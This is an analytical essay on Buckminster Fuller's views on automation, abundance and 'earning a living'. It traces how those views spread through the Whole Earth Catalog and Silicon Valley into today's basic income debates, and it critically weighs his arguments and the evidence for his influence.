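# Buckminster Fuller's influence on debates about AI and work, post-scarcity and basic income

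## What Fuller said about automation, jobs and abundance

Richard Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) was an American designer, inventor and lecturer. He is best known for the geodesic dome, a light, strong shell of linked triangles, and for the phrase "Spaceship Earth", which likens the planet to a vessel with a crew, limited supplies and no instruction book. He also argued that machinery was becoming productive enough to support everyone alive, so people should no longer have to earn a living. The *Whole Earth Catalog* of 1968 credited him as its inspiration. Advocates of a basic income (a regular cash payment to every person, with no work requirement or means test) quote him, and people who predict that artificial intelligence will make work optional now make similar claims.

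Harvard expelled Fuller twice. Between the expulsions he helped install machinery in a Canadian cotton mill, where, according to a 1970 article in Mother Earth News, he first saw how much value manufacturing adds to raw material. Anker (2011), in *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth*, relates that the Navy rejected him for poor eyesight, then accepted him when he offered it his family's pleasure boat on condition that he command it. Fuller later told environmentalists that he learned the military art of doing "more with less" while patrolling the coast of Maine on this boat. In 1927, out of work and still grieving for a daughter, he considered suicide. He resolved instead to find out what one person without money could do for humanity, and in *Inventions* he was still describing his life as that experiment when he was nearly 88. By then he had twenty-eight US patents and forty-seven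 honorary degrees, according to *Who Was Buckminster Fuller, Anyway?* in *Invention & Technology*, and had lectured at more than five hundred colleges and universities. Much of this life story comes from Fuller himself, and McCray (2016), in *Life as a Verb*, presents both the familiar picture of him as a visionary and another of him as a failure and self-promoter.

### Ephemeralization

Fuller (1938), in his first book, *Nine Chains to the Moon*, gave a chapter to ephemeralization, his term for technology's tendency to do more and more with less and less material, energy and labour, until one can "do everything with nothing". Lloyd Alter, in *Ephemerality*, quotes the reasoning as a formula: efficiency is doing more with less, therefore "efficiency ephemeralizes". This only restates a definition. Fuller's example of Henry Ford's assembly line has more substance. He took it as proof that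 products could keep getting better and cheaper, with no limit on productivity. Time's review, *Dymaxion Utopia*, notes that the 408-page book also discusses the Bible, taxes, death and world copper reserves, and makes twenty-two prophecies for the next decade.

Fuller also admired Ford for seeing that there were at last enough tools to look after all the living as well as the dead. He explained this in a 1970 interview, *Pirated transcription of interview videotaped by Raindance Corporation*, where he described history as an accumulation of tools. In his telling, ancient Egypt had only enough tools and know-how to look after the pharaoh's afterlife. As tools accumulated, the nobles could have an afterlife too, then the middle class, then everybody, and after that the same widening began again for life on earth. Craftsmen could never make enough goods by hand for everyone, so they had to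 make tools that would make the goods. The story is a parable rather than history, and it leaves out any fight over who gets a share.

The examples in Mother Earth News are more concrete. The quarter-ton Telstar satellite relayed as many messages as 150,000 tons of transatlantic cable. A dome house took 30 tons of material, a fifth of what most ordinary houses took. A miner who could dig about three tons of coal a day with hand tools could produce as much as fifty with proper equipment. Fuller used one word for both the material saved by the satellite and the dome and the labour saved by the mining equipment, but it is savings of labour that put wages at risk.

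### Enough for everyone

Fuller thought that each product took less and less to make, that there could now be enough for everybody, and that nobody in power had noticed. Thomas Malthus had taught that population grows faster than the food supply, and Fuller believed that every government and ideology since had built on that lesson. In a passage on the Buckminster Fuller Institute's website, headed *Dymaxion House Ford Museum*, he says the same of all the major religions and every book on economics. In his account, capitalists and Marxists disagreed only about who deserved to survive the shortage. In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969), he declared both systems extinct because science had found that there could be ample for all, "but only if the sovereign fences are completely removed", meaning nations' claims to their own territory and resources.

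In the same book, Fuller gives something like a proof that wealth can only grow. He distinguishes wealth from money, which cannot save a billionaire on a sinking ship. He defines wealth as the organized capability to keep people alive, healthy and free of restrictions, and measures it by the number of days ahead for which a society can support a given number of people. This capability consists of energy and know-how. Fuller cites physicists' finding that energy only changes form and so never runs out. He argues that know-how can only increase, because people learn something from every experiment, even if only that an old belief was false. He concludes that wealth increases every time people use it.

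The step about energy in Fuller's argument does not hold. Energy disperses into forms that can no longer drive a machine, so a society can run short of usable energy even though the total stays the same. Fuller partly concedes this. He compares fossil fuel to a car battery, fit only for starting the engine, and insists that industry must then run on the daily supply of energy from sunlight, wind, water and tide. His optimism therefore depends on the engineering claim that this supply is large enough and that people will build the equipment to capture it in time. That claim may well be true, but it does not follow from the conservation of energy.

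Fuller wrote that since 1900 the share of humanity living in reasonable health and comfort had risen from under 1 per cent to 44 per cent, although the supply of metal per person had fallen. He does not show how he arrived at either percentage. He also developed the World Game, a planning exercise whose players looked for ways to make the world's resources serve everyone. Twenty-six people first worked on it together for eight weeks in New York in 1969. In a signed statement of its purpose, Fuller claimed that the world was spending 200 billion dollars a year on preparing for war, and that the same resources, applied directly to human support, would bring everybody economic success within twenty-five years. The players' standard of success included 3,500 calories of food a day for each person, the intake of a hard labourer.

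Medard Gabel, a 24-year-old design student on the project, told Mother Earth News that it could all happen by 1980. The same article includes a more cautious estimate that people could extend the American standard of living to half of humanity without further mining if they scrapped the world's existing machinery and used the metal in up-to-date equipment. To reach the other half, Fuller would have needed more mining or better designs.

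### Life fellowships

Fuller saw the computer as a specialist that can go on "picking out the pink from the blue" day and night, and he expected it to displace human specialists altogether. He welcomed this. His reasons include a strange account of history in which the "Great Pirates", secret masters of the sea trade, founded the first schools to turn bright young men into narrow experts who would never see enough of the whole to become rivals. He offers no documents for the pirates and says we know so little about them because they were secretive. His argument that children are curious about everything, and that narrow jobs waste this curiosity, doesn't depend on the pirates. On that view, a clerk benefits when a machine takes over the job.

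In the *Operating Manual*, Fuller observes that mass production needs mass consumption, and he credits the labour movement with creating the customers by fighting for higher wages. If automation ends those wages, people will need another source of money or goods. Fuller thought everyone on a salary, professors included, was afraid that automation would end their chance of "earning a living", a phrase he took to mean earning the right to live. Basic income advocates now quote a version of this idea that a magazine printed in 1970. He believed this fear of automation was leading organized labour to hold it back. He proposed giving every person who is or becomes unemployed "a life fellowship in research and development or in just simple thinking".

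Fuller expected the fellowships to pay for themselves. He wrote that out of every 100,000 people engaged in research or plain thinking, one would probably make a breakthrough that more than paid for the other 99,999. That figure is a guess, since he cites no study of how often people make breakthroughs or what these are worth. If a fellowship cost $5,000 a year, for example, 100,000 of them would cost $500 million a year, or $20 billion over forty years, and the single breakthrough would have to be worth more than that. Whoever funded the fellows would also have to collect that value rather than lose it to the firms that use the invention. Some inventions would meet both conditions, but Fuller gives no reason to expect one from every 100,000 people who have lost their jobs.

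Fuller's precedent was the GI Bill, which paid for returning American soldiers' education. Several million young people left the forces after the Second World War, when wartime automation had left few jobs for them. Congress sent them to college and presented the money as a reward for service, so nobody had to think of it as a handout. In Fuller's telling, the know-how they gained led to the greatest prosperity in history. This is a fair argument for spending on education but a much weaker one for lifelong support, since the grants ran out and most of the veterans then went to work for wages.

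The radio programme Hearing Voices preserves a later, odder argument. Fuller and an oil geologist calculated the heat and pressure needed to form petroleum naturally, priced them at household electricity rates, and arrived at a million dollars a gallon. At that price, Fuller argued, it would be cheaper to pay commuters "handsomely to stay at home". But nobody actually pays that price for petroleum, so keeping commuters at home would not produce those savings.

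Fuller's life fellowship resembles a basic income, but it goes to people without jobs rather than to everyone, and it comes with a very loosely defined occupation. Fuller expected many fellows to start by going fishing, which he recommended as an excellent opportunity to think. He was inconsistent about who would qualify. Soon after proposing the scheme for the unemployed, he speaks of giving everybody a chance, and by the end of the book the life fellowship has become an annual one that anyone might accept without shame. He wrote that the steps would undoubtedly come within a decade, but they did not.

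The scheme also assumes that machines will do the production work and people will make the discoveries, because Fuller held that only humans can foresee and integrate the new tasks for the machinery. If machines came to make the breakthroughs too, the fellows' discoveries would no longer pay for their fellowships. The case for the scheme would then rest on Fuller's belief that people have a right to live without earning it, a moral claim that his calculation about breakthroughs does not support.

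### Design before politics

Fuller did not follow the proposal with a tax, agency or draft law. He thought of politics as a quarrel over scarce goods, which better tools would make pointless, and he called on planners, architects and engineers to take the initiative, an approach he called design science. The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Fuller on Design Science* quotes him on its aim, which was to "reform the environment" so that all of humanity succeeds and nobody gains at another's expense. He thought the obstacle was mostly ignorance. In a passage reproduced on the blog Futurist Gerd (2016), he blames politicians who "have yet to discover how much wealth is available for distribution" for the belief that only a job can earn a person the right to live.

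If politicians still disagreed, Fuller said, the dispute would "be resolved by the computer." He compared them to airline passengers, who sit calmly through a landing in fog because they trust the equipment. Politicians who could never give way to a rival, he argued, would give way to a machine without losing face. The comparison fails for political disputes because passengers all want to reach the same runway, while people who disagree about taxes or property want different outcomes. A computer cannot choose among those outcomes until somebody tells it whose wishes count.

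Fuller's promise of plenty was itself political, because it depended on ending national sovereignty. His designs had political uses too. From 1956, exhibitors at trade fairs from Kabul to Moscow filled his domes with consumer goods, and the domes became a symbol of "the strength of Cold War capitalism", according to the biography at the Online Archive of California. In *Insecure Predictions*, Rawes finds a similar political use in Fuller's maps of "energy slaves", which count the work of machines as if it were human labour. Rawes sees behind the maps' seemingly universal calculations a wish to secure stable foreign markets for American corporations.

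It is unclear who would pay. Fuller names two sources of money, the proceeds of breakthroughs and the world's military budgets, but nobody with the authority to redirect either. Gabel answered only that "the wealth is there" when he spoke to Mother Earth News about electrifying the world.

Fuller believed that ownership was going out of date. He had owned fifty-four cars, had got into the habit of leaving them at airports, and now rented one wherever he landed. But the rental company still owned the car, and if automated factories work the same way, most people will depend on machines that a few people own, and the owners will set the terms. In the Raindance interview, Fuller granted that technology was "very highly exploitable" by whoever managed to monopolize it, but he thought monopolists were already losing control of it because radio waves do not stop at borders.

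Fuller's principle for dividing the gains was that wealth, like air and sunlight, belongs to everybody. He complained that a master toolmaker in India earned in a month what the same work would earn in a day in Detroit. He wanted a new system of economic accounting to correct this, but while such a system can record who gets what, people still have to decide how to divide the wealth.

### Evidence of influence

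Many people have had ideas as broad as these, so tracing them to Fuller takes care. The best evidence is a citation, in which someone names him. The *Whole Earth Catalog*, in pages that East of Borneo (2016) reproduces, introduces his books with the sentence "The insights of Buckminster Fuller are what initiated this catalog". A documented link is a record that someone read Fuller, studied under him or worked with him. Gabel, who worked on the World Game at its Carbondale headquarters, would have such a link even if he had never named Fuller. If two people hold similar views but there is no citation or documented link, the only evidence is resemblance.

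Citations and links also need some caution, because someone who already believes that work is overrated may quote Fuller for his phrasing, and a person can sit through a fifty-hour seminar without being persuaded. Resemblance alone does not show influence, since similar ideas often have a common source or arise independently. John Maynard Keynes wrote about technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines faster than new work appears, in 1930, eight years before *Nine Chains to the Moon*. Anyone could draw lessons from Ford's assembly line, and people who watch a machine take over someone's job hardly need a book to make them wonder how that person will live. A resemblance starts to be evidence of influence only when it extends to details peculiar to Fuller. Almost anyone could have thought that machines will make everyone rich, but a proposal to pay the unemployed to think, on the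 ground that one in 100,000 will have an idea that covers the cost, would be hard to trace to anybody else.

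## The Whole Earth Catalog and Fuller's following in Silicon Valley

Fuller's ideas reached Silicon Valley largely through Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. In 1957, Brand was a nineteen-year-old student at Stanford University and feared a Soviet invasion. In his diary, quoted by the media historian Fred Turner in *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture* (2006), he predicted that an invasion would make him "a gear with its place on a certain axle of the Communist machine". Turner thinks that Brand dreaded regimentation of any kind, and that he and many of his contemporaries saw little difference between the Soviet soldier and the American office worker in a grey flannel suit.

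After Stanford, Brand spent two years in the army, and spent his weekends with artists in New York. Between 1963 and 1966 he worked on and off as a photographer and technician for USCO, short for "The US Company". Its members lived in an old Methodist church north of Manhattan and staged shows with slide projectors, strobe lights and recorded sound. They were keen readers of Fuller, of the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Brand picked up his interest in all three from them. He later wrote to Fuller and attended his lectures.

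In 1966 Brand began selling badges for twenty-five cents each that read "Why haven't we seen a photograph of the whole Earth yet?" According to MoMA's *Access to Tools*, he believed such a picture would unite people to deal with the planet's ecological problems. According to 421's *Whole Earth Catalog*, Fuller offered to help as soon as the two men met during the campaign. NASA's pictures of the whole planet soon followed, whether or not because of the badges, and Brand put one on the cover of his first catalogue.

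### What Brand printed

In 1968 Brand and his wife, Lois Jennings, sold books and goods from a truck to communes in the Southwest. That summer they started work on the first Whole Earth Catalog (1968), which cost five dollars. Brand listed things that were useful as tools or relevant to independent education, if they were good or cheap, not already common knowledge, and easy to get by post. "We are as gods and might as well get good at it," he wrote. He thought government, big business, schools and churches had handled their power badly, and he wanted individuals to educate themselves and shape their own surroundings.

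The first section, "Understanding Whole Systems", opens with Fuller. Below the sentence crediting him with initiating the Catalog, Brand reviewed four of his works. Brand admitted that people complained about Fuller's repetition, and compared the effect of his language to "suddenly discovering an extra engine in your car". Two crowded pages of extracts cover God, road safety and the structure of the universe. Readers could order Fuller's world map for four dollars. Students, "formal and informal", could buy six volumes of his planning documents for about a third of the full price.

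In one extract, Fuller argues that people no longer have to "earn a living", because the wealth that industry creates accumulates, unlike a Bronze Age craftsman's, and the living "has all been earned for us forever". He thought that political reform could not make people see this, and that they would give up the obsolete game of working to survive only when happier and more interesting games came along. In another extract, he says that in 1927 he gave up the rule that everyone who wants to survive must earn a living, and looked instead for useful tasks that nobody else was attempting.

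Fuller's views on work therefore reached the Catalog's first readers, and Whole Earth, a successor magazine, reprinted the entire 1968 issue thirty years later. The Catalog's publisher, the Portola Institute (1969), also listed *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* in a supplement, so anyone who sent for the book would have come across life fellowships. But a reader who agreed that nobody should have to earn a living would have found little in the first Catalog to act on. Its contents page lists books on tipis and home-made computers, but no title that suggests a guaranteed income. The story about 1927 was easier to act on because it described one man's career, which a young designer or programmer could imitate without waiting for the economy to change.

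Random House distributed *The Last Whole Earth Catalog* of 1971, which became a number-one bestseller and won the National Book Award in 1972. MoMA gives sales of over two million copies, while 421 puts sales of the prizewinning edition at one and a half million. At a party to mark the end of publication, Brand produced the remaining twenty thousand dollars and asked the guests to decide how to spend it.

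In the spring 1975 issue of his magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*, Brand printed Fuller's reply to a newspaper that had asked what the world would be like in 2025. If humanity survived that long, Fuller wrote, there would be "no thoughts whatsoever of earning a living", and money and debt would have disappeared. People would produce things only because they wanted to. He also said more than he had in the *Operating Manual* about who would get what. "That which is plentiful will be socialized," he wrote, and anything scarce would go only into research instruments and the tools that make other tools. Computers would continuously tally everyone's wishes, and a single world management would carry out whatever the majority wanted, changing course if the results were bad.

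This at least settles whose wishes the computer should follow, but it gives minorities no protection. The rule about scarce goods also makes little sense for something like seaside land, which nobody can mass-produce and researchers have no special use for. Fuller doesn't explain how factory owners would come to give up their factories.

Brand presented the end of paid work as a good story by placing the piece straight after his own editorial, which begins "Prediction is fiction". Seven years earlier he had credited Fuller with the whole enterprise, but in the editorial he cited "almost any Buckminster Fuller" as an example of a forecast that convinces because the forecaster believes in it so strongly. He suggested trusting people with long practical experience of how food, energy, materials and money move around. He also admitted to craving an economic collapse and went through his own magazine's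 failed predictions, including food shortages and that collapse.

### Technology without the office

Turner begins his explanation of Fuller's appeal with a conflict young Americans felt in the 1960s. They hated the bureaucracies that had built nuclear weapons, but didn't want to give up the cars, radios and stereos they had grown up with, which the same society had produced. In *Ideas and Integrities* (1963), Fuller proposed a way out through the Comprehensive Designer, "an emerging synthesis of artist, inventor, mechanic, objective economist and evolutionary strategist". This person would read government and corporate surveys and technical reports without ever becoming a full-time employee of either. Fuller thought that the designer, as an outsider, could see what the specialists inside these organizations could not, and could turn their technology into tools that met people's needs, making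 conventional politics irrelevant. On this view, the organizations were at fault rather than the machines, so people could use the technology without working for the organizations that produced it.

Fuller seemed to live this way himself. By the early 1960s he was travelling for more than two-thirds of every year, going from university to university and designing things with whoever was there. Turner points out that this was less new than it looked, since scientists in military laboratories had worked across institutions and disciplines during the Second World War. He adds that Fuller always claimed the rights to whatever his collaborations produced. According to a New Republic review of Alec Nevala-Lee's 2022 biography, *Inventor of the Future*, Fuller relied on students to build prototypes and domes without pay, took money from wealthy friends, and often had no reliable way to support his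 household except lecturing for fees.

The Comprehensive Designer and the life fellow both choose their own work, but only the fellow has a guaranteed income. A designer who refuses a salary still needs customers or a patron. That can suit someone with talent and connections, but it would do little for a clerk who has lost a job to a computer. It suited Brand, who in January 1966 helped to organize the Trips Festival, three nights of rock music, light shows and LSD in a San Francisco union hall. The festival took in $12,500, and Turner describes Brand's role there as that of a Comprehensive Designer.

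Turner's history also suggests why Brand's circle took up the tools but not the idea of a guaranteed income. He distinguishes the New Left, which marched and made demands of the government, from those he calls New Communalists, who hoped to change society by changing how they themselves thought and by living together. The novelist Ken Kesey, Brand's friend and collaborator, was firmly a New Communalist. In a speech at a 1965 rally against the Vietnam War, he told the crowd that marching would not stop the war, and he played "Home on the Range" on the harmonica. Fuller's impatience with politics appealed to New Communalists. But a guaranteed income needs a government to raise the money and pay it out, so Fuller's most enthusiastic readers were among those least likely to campaign for one.

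Brand's own account fits this explanation. In an interview that 421 quotes, he recalled Fuller's view that the world would soon get over the sudden loss of every politician, but that losing its scientists and engineers would be a disaster. Brand concluded that his time was better spent changing tools than trying to change human nature. Fuller had made this lesson easier to accept by tailoring his message to his listeners. Chu (2014), in *R. Buckminster Fuller's Model of Nature*, argues that Fuller won over the counterculture partly by appealing to its individualism and its love of the countryside.

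The communes tried doing without politics on a small scale, and it went badly. Turner writes in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* that the refusal to deal openly with conflict and power undermined the daily running of all but the communes with the strictest rules. By the end of the 1970s the movement had collapsed.

### From the Catalog to *Wired*

The Catalog's offices in Menlo Park were a few blocks from those of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who wanted computers to extend what people could think and do together. In December 1968 Engelbart showed three thousand computer engineers a system that let people in different places work on the same text using a mouse, a keyboard and a screen. Brand operated a video camera at the event, and later called it "just a gig". He also introduced the engineers to his other friends, and Engelbart and his chief engineer, Bill English, went to a commune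 to meet Steve Baer, the Catalog's authority on domes. Turner reports that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto and the hobbyists whose clubs gave rise to Apple saw the Catalog as a model of how information technology and the counterculture's ideals might fit together.

This gives Fuller, through Brand, a place in the history of personal computing, though not in its engineering. Engelbart took his inspiration from an article by Vannevar Bush, a leader of wartime science, and the Defense Department paid for much of his laboratory's work. Small machines, keyboards and the sense of having a computer to oneself were all in place by 1972. Brand helped supply the belief that such a machine could free its user from large organizations. In a 1995 *Time* article headlined "We Owe It All to the Hippies", he claimed much more, and Turner treats that claim as a myth with some truth in it.

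In the early 1980s Brand began to argue that computer engineers, rather than the failed communes, were the real heirs of the counterculture. In his introduction to Turner's chapter on Brand, the literary agent John Brockman recalls that a publisher paid an advance of $1.3 million for a *Whole Earth Software Catalog*. In 1984 Brand and the editor Kevin Kelly organized the first Hackers Conference in an old army barracks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Brand told the guests, who included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, that "information wants to be free". He also co-founded the WELL (Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link), an early system for group discussions by computer. Kelly later became the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, which first appeared in 1993.

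These documented links between people are good evidence that Brand's circle carried its outlook into the computer business. They are weaker evidence of Fuller's influence, because each step adds people with ideas of their own. Brand's remark about information recalls Fuller's claim that know-how can only grow. But Fuller's argument about earning a living concerned expenses such as rent, which people would still have to pay even if all the information they wanted were free.

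Apple's admiration for Fuller was more direct. Wozniak called him "the twentieth century's Leonardo da Vinci", and in 1997 the company included him in its "Think Different" advertisement, which saluted "the crazy ones" and showed him for about two and a half seconds alongside figures such as Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King Jr. The company honoured him as a misfit and did not mention his views on wages. Fuller had dismissed an Apple computer as a toy when Steve Jobs showed him one in 1980, according to The New York Review of Books.

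### Verdicts and second thoughts

Theodore Roszak, the historian who gave the counterculture its name, thought little of Fuller's ideas but concluded that Fuller and his Bay Area disciples did much to shape "the style and expectations of the computer industry". Roszak had shared platforms with Fuller and tried to appreciate his books. In *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, Roszak (2000) says he never found a statement of Fuller's that was at once "original, true, significant, and understandable". He compares Fuller to the showman P. T. Barnum and could not tell Fuller's optimism from egomania. Still, he repeatedly saw audiences leave Fuller's lectures full of hope.

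Roszak had no wish to flatter Fuller, so his opinion on this point is more credible than an admirer's. But it is still an opinion about a mood, and he doesn't trace any product or company policy to Fuller. Reason's *Buckminster Fuller Helped Inspire Our Future* goes further and says that personal computing was indebted to Fuller's ideas, above all ephemeralization. That claim is harder to accept, because engineers had their own reasons for making computers smaller and cheaper.

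Nevala-Lee discovered Fuller through the Catalog as a teenager and began as an admirer. Working through Fuller's enormous archive, he found that Fuller had lied about his grades, his naval service and his failed businesses, and had often taken credit for other people's ideas. Brand's 1968 review repeats one of the untruths, Fuller's story that he once spent two years in silence. Nevala-Lee found that, if anything, Fuller "never stopped talking" in those years. Drawing on Nevala-Lee's book, The New Republic portrays Fuller as a man who misunderstood politics and had little regard for trade unions, although in the *Operating Manual* he had credited organised labour with creating the mass market.

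The stories Fuller made up about himself don't cancel his influence, since people can learn from a story that isn't true, but they matter to anyone who takes his life as evidence that a gifted person can stop worrying about money and rely on the universe to provide. Nevala-Lee still calls him "indispensable, both as a role model and as a cautionary tale", and compares him with Jobs, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. Jobs met Fuller and praised the Catalog in public. The comparisons with Musk and Bezos rest only on resemblance. Nevala-Lee likens Musk to Fuller as an outsider who disrupted established industries, and Bezos to Fuller because Amazon sells ephemeralization.

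Brand's regrets began with domes. In 1994 he apologized for having promoted them, saying that they wasted space high up, could not be divided into rooms, and "couldn't grow or adapt". Lloyd Kahn, who had co-edited several editions of the Catalog and published popular guides to dome-building, had already turned against them, remarking that vertical walls don't catch dust and that rain doesn't sit on them. Fuller's own dome house in Illinois leaked until he covered it with shingles. Brand and Kahn were criticizing domes as places to live, not Fuller's views about work.

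In recent years Brand has turned to maintenance. According to the Hoover Institution, he discusses it in an EconTalk podcast interview in connection with subjects ranging from a round-the-world sailing race to the rise of AI, though his focus is upkeep rather than employment. Osnos, in *Maintenance*, quotes the introduction to Brand's latest book, where Brand writes that every living thing spends "a great deal of time and toil" maintaining itself and its surroundings. This is hard to reconcile with the passage he printed in 1968. If he is right, nobody can earn a living "forever", because a person or a machine will always have to repair whatever provides it.

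## Fuller's "earning a living" quotation in the case for basic income

People who quote Fuller on work today usually quote one paragraph from *New York* magazine rather than his books. The magazine printed it on 30 March 1970, about three weeks before the first Earth Day, in Elizabeth Barlow's article "The New York Magazine Environmental Teach-In". The Software Sustainability Institute's *Putting myself out of a job* reproduces the paragraph with its full reference. Fuller starts by rejecting the "absolutely specious notion" that everybody has to earn a living. He says one person in ten thousand can make a technological breakthrough capable of supporting all the rest. He thinks people keep inventing jobs because they falsely believe that everyone must justify their right to exist through drudgery, and the result is "inspectors of inspectors and people making instruments for inspectors to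 inspect inspectors". He says people's true business is to go back to school and think about whatever interested them before somebody told them to earn a living.

Fuller does not mention a basic income or any other payment in the paragraph. He had proposed life fellowships in a book the year before, but readers who know only the magazine version learn of his claim that work is unnecessary, not how people would support themselves without it.

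The Institute also reprints a comment from the same article by Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich also wanted people to work less, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thought Americans were moonlighting so that they could "continue to cycle junk through their houses", and he wanted the country to work out how much it really needed and produce that in a relaxed way. He also favoured smaller families, and was a Malthusian of the kind Fuller complained about. The magazine's readers therefore saw Fuller's argument from plenty alongside Ehrlich's argument from limits, while later readers have mostly seen only Fuller's.

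### How the quotation spread

By 2012 the paragraph was circulating online. A reader sent it to New Escapologist, a magazine for people who want to escape their jobs, which ran it as *Best Escapological quotation ever?* (2012). The Idler's *Idle Thought for the Day* (2014) used it to argue for lifelong learning and against "wage slavery". The left-wing People's Tribune, in *Must everyone 'earn a living,' asks futurist?*, replaced the references to inspectors, Malthus and Darwin with ellipses, and cut "absolutely specious" without marking the omission.

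The physicist Sean Carroll turned the quotation, which he had seen on Facebook, into an argument for a minimum income. He endorsed "the underlying philosophy" in *Is Work Necessary?* (2013), a post on his blog Preposterous Universe. He added the means of carrying it out himself, fairly high taxes with most of the money going back to everyone as an income that might be enough to live on. People could still work and earn more. He did not consider this socialism, because it would leave the free market and the ownership of the means of production alone. He was less sure of the result than Fuller had been. He called the idea perhaps "hopelessly utopian", saw no political will for it, and wondered whether a population free to loaf would innovate less.

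Jason Kottke republished Fuller's paragraph on his blog in *This Nonsense of Earning a Living* (2018), adding only that technology could generate much more wealth than in 1970. He used it again the next year in *The Robots Are Coming for Our Jobs (Thank God)*, after Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, spoke about automation at the South by Southwest festival. She said people should be excited when toll collectors no longer have to collect tolls, but they aren't because "if you don't have a job, you are left to die". She said automation could give people more time for education, art, science and invention.

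Kottke put Fuller's paragraph underneath these remarks and thanked Clayton Cubitt for noticing the connection. Open Culture's *Buckminster Fuller Rails Against the "Nonsense of Earning a Living"*, which picked up the story from Kottke, then described Ocasio-Cortez as "echoing Fuller". She does not name him in the passages either site quotes. The evidence for the connection is that their views are similar, but many people who have never read Fuller would also like toll collectors to have time for art.

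### One person in ten thousand

Basic income advocates often propose $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. Paying that to ten thousand people would cost $120 million a year, so the single breakthrough in Fuller's paragraph would have to yield that much every year for as long as people depend on it. His book gives the ratio as one in 100,000, which raises the figure to $1.2 billion a year. In *Artifacts of Buckminster Fuller*, Scott Carrier reports another version, in which one person with a better strain of rice or an improved transistor can support the next 1,000 people, or even 100,000.

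Some inventions, surely including the transistor, easily meet these thresholds, but it is harder to find enough of them. In a 2019 speech, *Universal Basic Income*, published by Union Square Ventures, the venture capital investor Albert Wenger put the gross cost of an American basic income at about $3.3 trillion a year. Covering that would take 27,500 breakthroughs at $120 million each, all paying out at the same time.

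As with the life fellowships, the money also has to reach the people it is meant to support. If the government taxed the proceeds at 35 per cent, the flat income tax rate Wenger suggests, the breakthrough would have to bring in about $343 million a year to raise $120 million for the ten thousand. Competition would turn part of the benefit into lower prices rather than income.

Lower prices help people who live on a fixed payment. Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, makes this point in a conversation that Tim O'Reilly (2016) recounts in *Machine money and people money*. Buchheit wants to tax the productivity of machines and pay everyone a "citizen's dividend", which would buy more each year as machine-made goods became cheaper. He accepts that things only people can provide would not get cheaper in the same way. Land would not get cheaper either, so rent might take most of a recipient's dividend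 even if televisions cost almost nothing.

Wenger would tax income from the first dollar and abolish various deductions, which brings the net cost of his plan down to about $1.5 trillion. Cutting or changing existing programmes such as food stamps would save perhaps $500 billion, and some mixture of a carbon tax, a financial transactions tax and a value-added tax would have to raise the remaining $1 trillion. He also considers paying newly created money directly into citizens' accounts, but admits that relying on this more heavily would require measures against inflation. His estimates are optimistic in places, but he points out that even the gross cost is only about 15 per cent of national output. That is a better argument for Fuller's conclusion than Fuller's own, because it depends on what the economy already produces rather than on breakthroughs.

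Fuller's one-in-ten-thousand argument also has a logical gap. If the one person already works in a laboratory, freeing the other 9,999 from their jobs adds nothing to what that person discovers. Fuller needs the further premise that nobody can tell in advance who the one will be, so society has to free everyone to find out. Scott Santens, an American campaigner for basic income, comes close to stating this premise in a speech he wrote in 2017, *It's Time for Technology to Serve all Humankind with Unconditional Basic Income*. He uses the term "Einstein Cost" for what everybody loses if a potential Einstein is too busy surviving on pointless jobs. That loss may be real, but some potential Einsteins would need a laboratory or a good teacher more than $1,000 a month.

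### Invented jobs

A reader of Carroll's blog objected that nobody invents jobs. A job exists, the reader argued, because one person needs something done and will pay another to do it, and McDonald's does not employ people to flip burgers as a charity. This is a serious problem for Fuller's argument, because if most jobs produce something that people want, output falls when workers leave them, and so does the revenue that would pay for a basic income.

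The objection goes too far, though, because a wage shows only that the work is worth something to whoever pays it. Two companies may each hire lawyers because the other has, and both might be better off if neither had. Governments also sometimes create work to keep people employed. Santens has this in mind when he argues against a job guarantee, a promise of public employment for anyone who wants it. He says that as machines improve, the guaranteed jobs would become as pointless as digging holes and filling them in, or "making inspectors to inspect inspectors". He doesn't credit the phrase to Fuller, but he mentions Fuller elsewhere in the speech, and the wording is too odd to be a coincidence.

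The best-known modern claim like this one comes from the anthropologist David Graeber's *Bullshit Jobs* (2018). Graeber defined such a job as one so pointless that even the person doing it cannot justify its existence, and he too was sympathetic to a basic income. Open Culture's article on Fuller borrows the word "bullshit". The connection between the two men is only a resemblance, and their evidence differs. Graeber collected accounts from people who thought their own work was useless, while Fuller's only example was inspectors, some of whom presumably helped keep bridges safe. Workers can also misjudge whether their work is useful, since a clerk who checks forms may never see the fraud that the checking prevents.

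Another of Carroll's readers pointed out that somebody still has to clean a blocked pipe. Santens answers this sort of worry by arguing that people with a basic income could refuse bad jobs, so employers would have to pay more to fill them. That seems right, and the higher pay would benefit whoever cleans the pipe. It would also raise the price of plumbing, so the basic income would buy a little less. How much less depends on how many jobs are unpleasant but necessary, which Fuller doesn't address in his paragraph.

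### Back to school

Fuller's prediction that people would return to study is the easiest of the three to test. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. It assigned people to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups should reflect the larger payments.

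The researchers reported in July 2024 that recipients did not abandon work, as critics of basic income had feared they would, but worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, or roughly eight working days a year. They spent the largest share of the extra time on leisure. Few signs emerged of a large return to school. Education did not increase significantly across the whole group, though younger recipients showed some sign of studying more. The preference for leisure would have troubled Fuller less than some advocates, because he thought highly of pastimes such as fishing.

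The payments were set to end after three years, and $12,000 a year is not enough for most adults in the United States to live on. Someone who would leave a warehouse job for a four-year degree if the income lasted for life might sensibly keep the job if it lasted only three years. The trial was also too small and too short to test Fuller's ratio. If one person in ten thousand can make a great breakthrough, a group of 1,000 has only about a one in ten chance of including such a person, who would have had three years to make it.

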